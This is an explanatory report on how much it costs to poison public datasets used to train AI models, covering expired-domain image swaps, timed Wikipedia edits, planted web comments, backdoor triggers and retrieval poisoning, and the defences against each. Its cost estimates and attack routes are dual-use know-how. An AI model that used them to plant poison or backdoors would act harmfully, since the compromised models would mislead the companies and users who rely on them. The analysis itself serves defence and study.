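# The cost of poisoning public datasets used to train enterprise AI systems

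## What it means to poison a public dataset, and how the cost is counted

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Public datasets are exposed to it because strangers can change much of what they contain. Suppose a company wants to train a model to sort photographs into categories but has too few photographs of its own. It takes a three-year-old public dataset of web addresses with short captions and downloads the picture at each address. Since the dataset was published, some of the websites' owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and other people have bought them. The company now downloads whatever the new owners serve and files it under the old captions. A new owner may serve an advertisement or nothing at all, but one who wanted the model to confuse two products could serve pictures made for that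 purpose, without breaking into the company's computers or changing the list of addresses.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined this weakness in real datasets and estimated that 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large ones. That price covers only placing the data. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the data survives into the set a company trains on and whether it then changes the finished model.

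### General damage, chosen targets and backdoors

The US standards body NIST distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or modifies training examples, while in model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Tampering with a public dataset is data poisoning, but it can also affect a company that uses a model someone else trained on that data.

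Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. In an early case, researchers padded spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on those messages began to reject legitimate mail. This kind of damage tends to be noticeable because the model's ordinary accuracy figures fall. Mislabeling training examples, the crudest way to cause it, may also require altering a large share of the training set.

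Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. NIST traces backdoor poisoning to BadNets, a 2017 project that added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to associate the patch with the new label and misclassified any image that carried it. Someone has to supply the trigger later, so the attacker needs access to the model's inputs as well as its training data. But typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out.

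The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on its goal, its target, and how much of each training example the attacker controls. For example, the new owner of a lapsed website can change the picture but not the caption. NIST calls attacks under that restriction "clean-label" and reports that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that this average hides how much harder some targets are than others. Any figure for the number of poisoned examples required therefore applies only to a particular goal, model and set of targets.

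### Lists of addresses and stored copies

Public datasets come in two forms. A URL-list dataset lists web addresses with labels or captions, and each user downloads a new copy of the content. A snapshot dataset is a copy of web content saved at one time, such as a Wikipedia dump.

LAION-5B lists the addresses of five billion images with captions but leaves out the images themselves, which total several hundred terabytes. Maintainers, the people who compile and publish such lists, omit the images partly because of their size. Carlini and colleagues also mention privacy and copyright. Users then download the images, often with a third-party tool. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what a listed address serves after the maintainer has looked at it. A maintainer can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that no longer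 matches if the file changes. The hash protects users only if their download tool checks it, and the check also rejects images that their rightful owners have merely resized.

A snapshot is a copy of a set of pages that a curator collects and distributes to everyone. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and releases regular dumps instead. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, also publishes new collections periodically. Changes made after the pages are copied do not affect the snapshot, but an edit that is live when they are copied stays in it even if a volunteer reverts the edit minutes later. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker exploits this by changing editable content shortly before a snapshot is taken.

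*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the NSA wrote with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes broad web crawls as even riskier. No trusted curator checks them for malicious edits, and no original, vetted version exists from which to compute a hash.

### From raw pages to a trained model

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large general dataset, typically low-quality internet text. They then fine-tune it for a purpose, such as answering questions helpfully or refusing dangerous requests, typically on a modest number of carefully written examples. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For pretraining, Souly and colleagues follow a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters.

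Raw crawled pages go through a curation pipeline that turns them into a training set before pretraining. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. Software extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, applies rules of thumb about quality and removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines add a classifier trained to score documents for quality. Any of these steps may remove planted text, even if it wasn't designed to. Inclusion probability is the chance that an attempted change ends up in the final training data.

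Researchers describe the amount of poison either as a poisoning rate, the poisoned share of all training items or tokens, or as a poison count, the number of poisoned items. The choice greatly affects any estimate of cost. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that attackers controlled a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker has to plant 260 million tokens in a training set of 260 billion, and more as models and their training sets grow. Souly and colleagues concluded that a fixed count is enough, after 250 documents sufficed for one kind of backdoor at every model size they tried. If they are right, an attacker needs no more poison for a larger dataset.

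### Four ways into a company's system

A company that adopts a supplier's pretrained model can take in public data without downloading any. The NSA warns that bad data can compromise both the model trained on it and models that others build on top of that model. Its guidance asks developers of pretrained models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This certification helps, but it covers only tampering that someone has already noticed.

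The company may also fine-tune a model on a public dataset, or train one in-house on public data, as with the image classifier. When it trains in-house, it downloads and filters the data itself, so it can at least check what it received.

The remaining way is live retrieval, in which the system looks up documents or web pages when a user asks a question and passes their text to the model along with the question. An attacker who has altered one of those pages can influence the answer, but the model's parameters don't change, and the influence ends when the page drops out of the search results. NIST therefore lists control of training data and control of material read at run time as different attacker capabilities.

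Surveys sometimes group attacks on training data with attacks on retrieval. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites the 250-document result, the 60-dollar estimate and an experiment called PoisonedRAG in a single paragraph on data poisoning. PoisonedRAG reached a success rate above 90% with five malicious documents per target question, which a search had to retrieve for the model to read when it answered. The 250 documents had to change a model lastingly during training, so the PoisonedRAG result does not show that five documents can now do what used to take 250.

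### The cost equation

Say that an attacker needs n poisoned items in the final training data. Each attempt to get one in costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the attacker also has fixed costs F that do not depend on the number of attempts. If one attempt in fifty succeeds, each success takes fifty attempts on average. So the attacker needs about n/p attempts, and

expected cost ≈ F + (n/p) × c

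*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number of web pages an attacker would have to try as n/p, where n is the number of attempts that must succeed and p is the chance that any one does. To get p, it multiplies the chance that a page accepts outside text, the chance that crawling and text extraction preserve that text, and the chance that the text passes the filters. If any one of these chances is very small, p is too, and the attacker has to try many more pages.

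All the numbers in this example are invented. An attacker needs 200 poisoned documents, 2% of attempts succeed, each attempt costs $0.05, and preparation costs $1,000. The attacker therefore needs 10,000 attempts, which cost $500 and bring the total to $1,500. If stricter filtering cuts the success rate to 0.2%, the attacker needs 100,000 attempts and the total rises to $6,000. If the filtering doesn't change but the attacker needs only 100 documents, the total falls only to $1,250, because preparation still costs $1,000.

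The equation is a rough guide and can mislead because it treats p as a steady yield. That is reasonable if the attempts are independent. In the invented example, the attacker would then need 10,000 attempts, give or take about 700. But planted documents tend to resemble one another, and a filter that rejects one may reject them all. In that case, 2% might mean a one-in-fifty chance that the whole campaign gets through, and more attempts of the same kind would not help.

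The price per item, c, can also vary. Whoever buys a lapsed domain gains control of every listed image on it. Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker buys the domains with the lowest price per image first, so the price per image rises as the attacker buys more. Their figure of 60 dollars is per year because domain registrations expire.

Carefully selecting which examples to poison makes an attack stronger than choosing them at random, so an attacker who spends more on preparation may need fewer poisoned items (a smaller n). *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that this selection took about 76 GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor) for one small benchmark, which counts towards the fixed cost, F. The paper argues that defences tested only against random selection look better than they are.

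Some researchers use "cost" to mean something other than money. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) uses it for the total amount by which an attacker shifts the labels in the data. Such results concern how much tampering an attack needs, and converting them to a price would require knowing how much it costs to change a label.

### Cheap attacks and worthwhile attacks

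A cheap attack is not necessarily cost-effective, because that also depends on the attacker's gain, the chance of detection and the price of other ways to achieve the same end. Suppose the hypothetical 1,500-dollar attack has a one in ten chance of earning the attacker 20,000 dollars. On average it brings in 2,000 dollars, for a profit of 500 dollars. Even a modest risk of prosecution would eliminate that profit. If a deceptive email to an employee offers the same chance of the same prize but costs only 100 dollars, an attacker motivated by money will send the email instead.

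*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes a similar argument about attacks on machine learning in general. It considers an attack impractical if getting the necessary information about the victim's system would be unreasonably costly, and suggests that this is why so few attacks had become known. The argument is weaker for public datasets. Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the victim and has read only the list of addresses that the maintainer publishes.

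The 2022 survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* predicted that methods for detecting poison would make attacks more expensive and might discourage some people from trying. That may be right, but detection raises the cost of an attack only where somebody uses it. Carlini and colleagues found that hardly any URL-list datasets came with a way to verify the downloaded content.

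### What each kind of study measures

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already modify the training data. To address this gap, Carlini and colleagues estimated c by looking up what it would cost to take control of content that real datasets include. Graf and colleagues estimate p by simulating the placement of text on real crawled pages and following it through extraction and filtering. Training experiments such as those of Souly and colleagues measure n. In these experiments, the researchers add the poison to the pretraining or fine-tuning data themselves and then test the finished model, so the results don't show how hard it would be for an outsider to get the poison in.

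Other researchers look for planted material in data that people use. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, searched public crawls for the output of tools that opponents of AI have deployed against crawlers. Finding such output proves that some of it got through, but calculating p also requires knowing how much was released.

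## What it costs to control images in datasets published as lists of web addresses

In August 2022, Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of taking over images in ten datasets published as lists of URLs by asking a domain registrar for the prices of the expired domains on those lists. They also bought a few of the domains to see whether anyone was still downloading the datasets, and trained a model on a private copy of one dataset after replacing some of its images. The paper's best-known figure, $60, comes only from the cost estimate.

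The paper came out in 2023 and was revised in 2024, and some budgets and percentages differ between the two versions. The prices, shares and download counts below come from the 2023 version, which uses a budget of $10,000. The account of the defences mostly follows the 2024 version.

### How one address comes to have two views

Split-view poisoning gets its name because the maintainer and a later user can see different things at the same address. The attacker doesn't have to plan ahead, since the dataset may already be years old when the attacker buys a domain. But the purchase doesn't change copies downloaded earlier, so it can't affect a company that still trains on images it saved in 2021.

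### How the researchers priced the domains

Carlini and colleagues looked up the datasets' domains in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names, to find those that had expired. They then checked the prices that the registrar Google Domains quoted for the top 10,000 domains in each dataset. They counted an expired domain as buyable only if it was for sale.

They ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar, which is the number of listed images on a domain divided by its price. In an invented example, one domain holds 5,000 listed images and costs $12, while another holds 20,000 but costs $2,000 because the seller thinks the name is valuable. The first gives about 417 images per dollar and the second gives 10, so the attacker buys the first. Adding up prices and images down the ranking produces a budget curve, which shows what share of the dataset any sum of money would buy.

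At $10,000, that share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten datasets. The table gives the figures for four of the older ones. CC3M (Conceptual Captions 3M) is a set of captioned web images, and the other three contain photographs of faces.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $10,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2018 | 3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.11% | at least 29 |
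| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.23% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.79% | at least 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.48% | at least 15 |

Older datasets have more images on expired domains, as one would expect, since their websites have had longer to disappear. The share of images on buyable domains is much smaller than the share on expired domains, because the other expired domains were not for sale, cost too much, or the researchers had not priced them. The buyable shares are better read as minimums, partly because the researchers may not have priced every expired domain.

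New datasets are also vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues analyzed COYO-700M, a list of about 700 million images, on the day it was released, 30 August 2022. They found that 0.15% of the images were already on expired domains, which would cost less than $10,000 in total to buy. The maintainers had spent nearly a year compiling the list, and some of the domains they visited early on had expired before they finished.

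### What $60 buys

LAION-400M contains a little over 400 million image-caption pairs, so 0.01% of it is about 41,000 images. Controlling them for $60 a year costs roughly 0.15 cents per image. Assuming a domain costs about $12 a year to register, $60 pays for five domains, which would have to host an average of about 8,000 of the listed images each. The low price therefore depends on a few lapsed websites that once hosted many images.

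An attacker who wants more images has to buy domains that provide fewer images per dollar. For COYO-700M, $60 bought about 70,000 images, at less than a tenth of a cent each, while $10,000 bought about a million, at about one cent each. These figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough, but scaling up the $60 figure would underestimate the price of controlling 1% of a dataset.

The paper also claims more broadly that less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets, though the caption to the budget curve says only that this is "often" the cost. The claim matters little for the small datasets, because 0.01% of PubFig is six photographs. Percentages can also mislead at the higher budget, where PubFig's 0.48% is about 280 images and COYO-700M's 0.15% is about a million.

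Carlini and colleagues chose 0.01% because earlier experiments had poisoned models with about that share of the data. Those models were trained on only three million images, and the attacker could change both the images and their captions. LAION-400M is much larger, and someone who buys a lapsed domain in it can change the images but not the captions. The earlier results therefore could not show whether the $60 worth of images would have any effect.

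The $60 also leaves out the attacker's preparation (F in the cost equation), and it applies only if the victim downloads the images while the attacker owns the domains.

### Who was still downloading the lists

These prices would matter little if nobody still downloaded the datasets. To find out whether people still did, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They logged every request to those domains for six months from August 2022.

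The researchers served no poisoned images. Their server returned a "not found" error for every image request, which standard download tools skip, so users lost no images they would otherwise have received. On each domain's front page, the researchers posted a notice explaining the study and offering to return the domain to an owner who had let it lapse by accident, but nobody accepted.

About 15 million requests arrived per month, or six per second, but many had nothing to do with the datasets. Search engines and other crawlers visit old addresses too. The researchers therefore counted a download only if a single IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet) passed two tests within the same period:

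- **Recall:** it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses that were under the researchers' control, including at least one on each of the six domains.
- **Precision:** at least half of its requests to those domains were for addresses in the dataset.

The precision test excludes crawlers that visit a whole website, and the recall test excludes those that request only a few of the images. For CC3M, the server logged about 51,000 image requests per month from 2,401 IP addresses. Of those addresses, 2,007 passed the precision test, 70 passed the recall test, and 64 passed both. Those 64 addresses made 28,000 of the monthly requests.

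Over the six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. That is an average of about 13 per dataset per month, and even the least popular datasets had at least three.

Two other observations make it likely that these were dataset downloads. Most of the visitors requested the addresses in exactly the order they appear in the list, which is random. And 77% of the traffic carried the identifying text of an outdated browser, which is written into the code of img2dataset, a popular tool for downloading the images in such lists. Some users finished in a few hours, while others took weeks.

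The count is probably too low, because the recall test would miss a company that spreads a download over many machines with different IP addresses. It would also miss many people who download only part of a dataset, as most users of the largest lists do. For example, LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of images from the much larger LAION-2B-en, so anyone who downloads it requests only some of the larger list's addresses.

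But the 800 downloads can't be counted as 800 poisoned models, because the logs don't show who the users were or whether they trained anything, and may count a user who downloaded the same list twice as two users. An attacker who wants to harm one company has to own the domains when that company downloads the list, and may pay for years of registration without that ever happening. Given the monthly download figures, an attacker willing to poison any user's model has a much shorter wait.

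### Whether swapped images change a model

For the training test, Carlini and colleagues replaced images only in their own copy of LAION-400M. They trained one CLIP model, a type of model that learns from image-caption pairs to turn pictures and text into lists of numbers, so that a picture's list is close to that of the text describing it. A CLIP model can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the name of each category and picking the closest.

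The first of two attacks aimed to make the model put a particular picture into the wrong category. It targeted ten categories from ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000, whose names each appeared in at least 1,000 captions on domains that could be bought cheaply. For a category such as "apple", the attack took 1,000 images with "apple" in the caption and replaced them with copies of one unrelated picture, so that the trained model would classify that picture as an apple. This worked for six of the ten targets.

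The second attack targeted the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP to recognise sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures. The researchers chose ten harmless pictures. For each, they found 1,000 images on buyable domains with captions that LAION-400M had marked as unsafe, and replaced those images with copies of the harmless picture. The filter then flagged the harmless picture as unsafe in 90% of cases according to the paper's appendix, or "above 90%" according to its main text.

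For each target, the attacker replaced 1,000 of the dataset's 400 million images, or 0.00025%. (The appendix incorrectly gives a figure ten times smaller.) That is one fortieth of the 0.01% yardstick, even though the attacker had no control over the captions. But the researchers attacked all 20 targets at once to avoid the expense of training the model repeatedly, so the training data contained about 20,000 replaced images, or 0.005%. Nobody knows if 1,000 replaced images would have worked as well for a single target on its own.

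The success rates are also imprecise because there were so few targets. Even if the ten categories were a random sample, six successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. Each attack changed how the model treated one picture the attacker had chosen in advance, so these were not backdoors, and the paper doesn't claim any effect on other pictures.

The images for this test did not come from the $60 purchase. To make the model label a picture as an apple, an attacker needs captions that mention apples, and the cheapest domains may not have enough of them. The researchers therefore looked for domains with suitable captions and set a limit of $1,000 for all ten categories together, with the same limit for the ten harmless pictures. If they spent the whole budget, 10,000 useful images cost ten cents each, against 0.15 cents for images bought without regard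 to their captions. The $1,000 figure is an upper limit on the price of the images behind a measured effect. The paper gives no separate price for attacking a single picture. It would not simply be a tenth of $1,000, since one domain can hold suitable captions for several targets.

The test also did not measure inclusion probability, because every replaced image went into training, as if the victim had downloaded the list and used whatever arrived. Many companies would check the images first. Since all 1,000 images for a target were copies of one picture, a routine search for duplicates could remove nearly all of them. LAION-400M's makers also used CLIP to discard pairs in which the picture didn't fit the caption, and a company that repeated this check after downloading might notice that a picture captioned "apple" showed something else. The researchers tested neither precaution, so the success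 rates apply to a victim who takes neither.

### Hashes and the images they throw away

Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers add a cryptographic hash of each image to the list. An attacker can't practically construct a different image with the same hash, so split-view poisoning doesn't work against anyone whose download tool checks the hashes.

Rejecting images whose hashes don't match the originals also discards a lot of good data. The researchers compared the original CC3M files from 2018 with a new download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, usually in a harmless way such as resizing. A user who required matching hashes would have lost 62% of the images still available and kept a third of the original dataset.

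The value of those lost images depends on the dataset. In PubFig, 52% of the images that still downloaded had changed, compared with 29% in FaceScrub. Face classifiers that the researchers trained on unchanged images recognised the right person in 88% of FaceScrub's changed images, so most of those were still usable, but in only 47% of PubFig's. Many of PubFig's changed files no longer showed a recognisable face, for instance because the website now served a placeholder, and a user would be better off without them. Resizing can also spoil a photograph that looks fine, because these lists give the face's coordinates in the original image, and the same coordinates can miss the face in a resized copy.

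A perceptual hash is computed from how an image looks, so a resized copy still matches. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes. Checking images against them keeps more of the data than checking against cryptographic hashes, but Carlini and colleagues do not accept them as protection, because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

FaceScrub and PubFig both had cryptographic hashes before the study, but neither had an official download tool. The researchers examined the six most popular unofficial tools for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The one for PubFig required the user to run a separate program.

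After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began publishing hashes of their images: CC3M, the larger Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a checking option to the widely used tool img2dataset. COYO-700M and VGG Face are not on the paper's list of adopters.

A hash can only show that an image hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash. For LAION-400M, the original image files no longer existed when the researchers studied it, so the hashes presumably come from a later download. If an attacker had swapped an image before that download, the poisoned version would now have a valid hash. This is probably a small worry, since the researchers looked for signs of the attack in LAION-400M and found none. The defence also relies on the maintainer being honest and keeping the list secure, because anyone who can alter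 the list can alter its hashes.

### What has changed since 2022

No one seems to have published a repeat of the price survey or the download count in 2025 or 2026. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues still described research on poisoning pretraining data as scarce. The $60 figure is now four years old, and the lists it describes have since gone through a major change for another reason.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION, which publishes the dataset, temporarily took all its datasets down. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which is still a list of links with captions and contains 5.5 billion pairs (LAION, 2024). According to The Decoder, LAION removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. The clean-up targeted known illegal images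 and did not address the expired domains among the remaining links.

It is less clear whether the new version comes with hashes that a user could check. heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, a news report, describes the databases as containing each image file's address and hash. LAION's announcement, however, mentions hashes as part of the lists it used to find illegal material. A company that wants to rely on hashes would need to confirm that the files it downloads contain them and that its tool checks them.

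The older lists have not entirely disappeared. LAION's projects page, *Open by default*, keeps earlier releases for reference as historical datasets and still offers the img2dataset tool. A user had uploaded what appeared to be the original LAION dataset to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, the Hugging Face page for that copy, now labels it out of date and directs visitors to the new version. Other copies and subsets may still be in use. If the pattern with age that Carlini and colleagues found holds, more of the domains in those copies will have expired by now than in 2022.

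Buying expired domains for malicious purposes is an established practice outside machine learning. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that detects re-registered domains in companies' internet traffic. It describes attackers who put malicious content on such domains to reach people who trusted the old website and keep returning to it. The study isn't about training data, but a tool that downloads images from an old list of addresses also requests content from domains that may have changed hands.

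## How much planted text would reach Wikipedia snapshots and web crawls

Editing a Wikipedia article or commenting on a blog post usually costs nothing, but it gives an attacker less control than buying a lapsed domain. An editor may revert the change, a moderator may delete the comment, and a developer's filters may discard the whole page. The cost of planting text therefore depends heavily on the probability that the text ends up in the dataset. Researchers have estimated parts of this probability without altering any live website. Carlini and colleagues used Wikipedia's public edit history, and Graf and colleagues planted text in saved copies of crawled pages.

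### Why a reverted edit can stay in a snapshot

Volunteers who revert a bad edit on English Wikipedia do so within five minutes about half the time. A bad edit made at a random time is therefore unlikely to still be there when a snapshot copies the article, but an attacker who can predict when the article will be copied has a better chance. In 2022, Wikipedia took a snapshot of its English edition twice a month. Each snapshot took nearly a day and copied the articles in a fixed order, at almost the same pace as the one before. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict when a snapshot would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes.

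A prediction this rough is useful only because some bad edits last longer than that. To find out how many, the researchers identified reversions among all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 by the comments editors typically leave with them. They assumed each reversion undid the edit just before it and measured the time between the two. About 35% of reversions took more than 30 minutes, and 32% took more than an hour.

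These reversion times are probably underestimates, since some reversions undo older edits. They also cover only edits that somebody reverted, so they describe edits that look wrong to a human reader and exclude false statements that no volunteer ever notices.

### How many edits would arrive in time

A malicious edit misses the snapshot if the attacker makes it after the article has been copied, or if a volunteer reverts it before then. Editing earlier reduces the first risk but gives volunteers more time to notice the edit.

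Carlini and colleagues could not tell exactly when a past dump had copied each article. They used the edits it included and left out to narrow the time to an interval, then assumed the worst timing for the attacker within that interval. Suppose the dump copied an article at some point between 2:00 and 2:50. The calculation counts an edit at 2:10 as too late, even though the dump may not have copied the article until 2:40. An edit at 1:55 is early enough, but it has to survive until 2:50, and its chance of doing so is the share of reversions that take longer than 55 minutes.

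The average chance of success across all articles was 6.5%. This is much lower than the 32% of reversions that took more than an hour, because the researchers counted any edit that might have been too late as a failure. They also chose the timing that worked best in hindsight, which favored the attacker, but they think an attacker could use older dumps to find timing that was nearly as good.

The 6.5% estimate leaves out obstacles such as Wikipedia's limits on how fast a user can edit and its bans on IP addresses. Carlini and colleagues accept that these would probably keep a real attacker from altering that much of the encyclopedia. Even to get 250 altered articles into one snapshot at that rate, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits, probably within about a day. But the estimate also assumes only one attempt per article, while an attacker interested in a few articles could restore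 an edit after a volunteer removed it. The 6.5% is thus a cautious estimate of how well the timing works, and gives little indication of how many edits one person could make before being blocked.

The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, which makes the copying times easier to predict. Some of the lowest figures may be misleading, because the intervals are wide where people edit rarely, and the cautious method then gives a very low result whatever the real risk. Models for languages other than English also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. For example, the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model from Google, was trained only on Wikipedia.

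Carlini and colleagues point out that 6.5% is far more than earlier poisoning attacks required, which was often about 0.01% of the training data. But the 6.5% is a share of Wikipedia, and Wikipedia's share of the training data varies. It made up more than three-quarters of the original BERT's training text, so the poisoned share there would be nearly as large. In Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for training language models, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents according to Graf and colleagues, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the dataset. This small share would be less of an obstacle if the number of poisoned documents needed doesn't grow with the dataset, as Souly and colleagues concluded.

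### Copying in random order and waiting a day

Carlini and colleagues propose two defences. In the first, Wikipedia would copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that nobody could predict when a given article would be copied. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. A bad edit visible for 2.5 of the 24 hours has roughly a one in ten chance of being copied, so the defence would protect about 89.5% of articles.

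The remaining 10.5% is higher than the 6.5% estimated for an attack on undefended dumps because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate and the 10.5% is a plain average raised by a few long-lived edits, not because random order helps the attacker. It is fairer to compare the 10.5% with the 32% of reversions that take more than an hour, which is roughly the success rate of an attacker who can time every edit to within an hour before the copying. Random order would protect less if the attacker used many accounts to keep restoring the edit.

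In the second defence, Wikipedia would copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections that moderators had made in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the share of malicious edits that reach the snapshot from 50% to 10%. The moderators would have to be trusted, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Neither defence works well for articles that few people watch, or against changes that look harmless to a human reader.

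The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since changed its dumps, although for other reasons. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) lists the aims as guaranteeing a level of service and turning off the old export. In January 2026, the foundation decided to dump each wiki once a month instead of twice and to publish a new kind of export alongside the old files (Wikimedia, 2026). Monthly dumps give an attacker fewer chances a year but don't change the odds of any one attempt.

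The new exports come from a different process, which uses an internal table of every page's current text that Wikimedia updates daily (*Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). The timing estimates from 2022 therefore can't be applied to the new files, and no one seems to have published updated estimates. Some users will also stay with the old system. Wikimedia asks users on its downloads page to switch to the new exports, but it has no plan to stop making the old file of current articles, which is probably the most useful one for training a language model.

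None of these notes mentions random order or a review delay, so a company should not assume either defence is in place. According to Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), the new exports come with cryptographic hashes (SHA-256 checksums). However, these will match even if the published file contains a malicious edit.

### Following a comment through a web crawl

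Both defences rely on people who watch for bad edits and on a curator who controls when the copy is made. A general web crawl covers millions of sites with no shared moderators, but an attacker can't be sure which pages a crawler will visit or whether the text will survive the curation pipeline.

Graf and colleagues estimate the inclusion probability by multiplying three probabilities in an analysis they call HALFLIFE. They applied it mainly to public comments, which let outsiders add text to pages they don't own. The first factor is the probability that a page accepts outside text. To estimate it, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl collection and found comments on 3.4% of them. Because the pages came from a crawl, sites that block crawlers were already excluded.

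For the second factor, they replaced comments in the saved pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They ran the software that Dolma 3's makers use to extract a page's main text, and 71.9% of the planted comments remained in the extracted text. They also set up a private copy of WordPress, the most common blogging software, and confirmed that a newly posted comment appeared in both the page's code and the extracted text.

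The third factor is the share of pages that passed Dolma 3's filters. First, 28.8% of the pages passed rules on matters such as length, repetition and blocked addresses. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the pages that were left passed a quality classifier. Multiplying the three rates gives 5.5%. The researchers also ran a deduplication step, which made no difference. The full calculation, starting from 100,000 crawled pages, is as follows.

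| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the general rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the tests for English | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

That is an inclusion probability of about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion here.

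Most of the losses after extraction seem to have little to do with the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends largely on the rest of the page. This would also explain why survival did not rise significantly when the researchers had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived.

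The cost equation, which assumes independent attempts, is therefore more reliable for comments. If the outcome depends mostly on the page, attempts on many unrelated websites should succeed or fail largely independently. A pipeline that looked for repeated passages within pages could change that, since it might detect the same planted comment wherever it appeared.

Graf and colleagues stress that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3. The comparison shows how much text an attacker could reach through comment sections, but it assumes the attacker posts on every page with comments in the crawl. The first percentage is also a share of crawled pages, while the second is a share of the documents left after filtering.

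### Whether 250 pages take 190,000 attempts or 6,300

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned pages were enough for one kind of backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13% per attempt, planting that many would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they judge feasible with automated commenting, though they did not try it on live sites.

But most of those 190,000 attempts involve no posting, because the attacker finds no comments on 96.6% of the pages and moves on. Once posted, a comment has about a 4% chance (71.9% × 5.5%) of ending up in the training set. Getting 250 comments into the training set would therefore take only about 6,300 posts.

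In the cost equation, c is multiplied by 190,000 if it is the price of looking at a page, and by 6,300 if it is the price of posting a comment. Multiplying the price of a comment by 190,000 would make the attack look 30 times as expensive as it is.

The 3.4% is probably too high, because it counts pages where the researchers detected comments, and many of these would not accept a post from a stranger. Some require an account. Others have closed the discussion, hold new comments for approval or block automated posts in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't reveal. Graf and colleagues report in their appendix that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (22.6%) had a form that anyone could use without an account. The appendix must describe a different sample, since it has more pages with comments than the main sample has pages in total, so the percentage is only a rough guide. The estimates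 below assume that it applies to the main sample.

| What counts as an attempt | Chance of inclusion | Attempts for 250 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Any crawled page, if every page with comments accepts the text | 0.13% | about 190,000 |
| Any crawled page, if 22.6% of pages with comments do | 0.03% | about 820,000 |
| Only pages that have accepted the text | 4% | about 6,300 |

The attacker would have to search four times as many pages but would still post the same number of comments. An attacker willing to create accounts could use more of the pages but would pay more for each one.

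### Why advertisements do not get through

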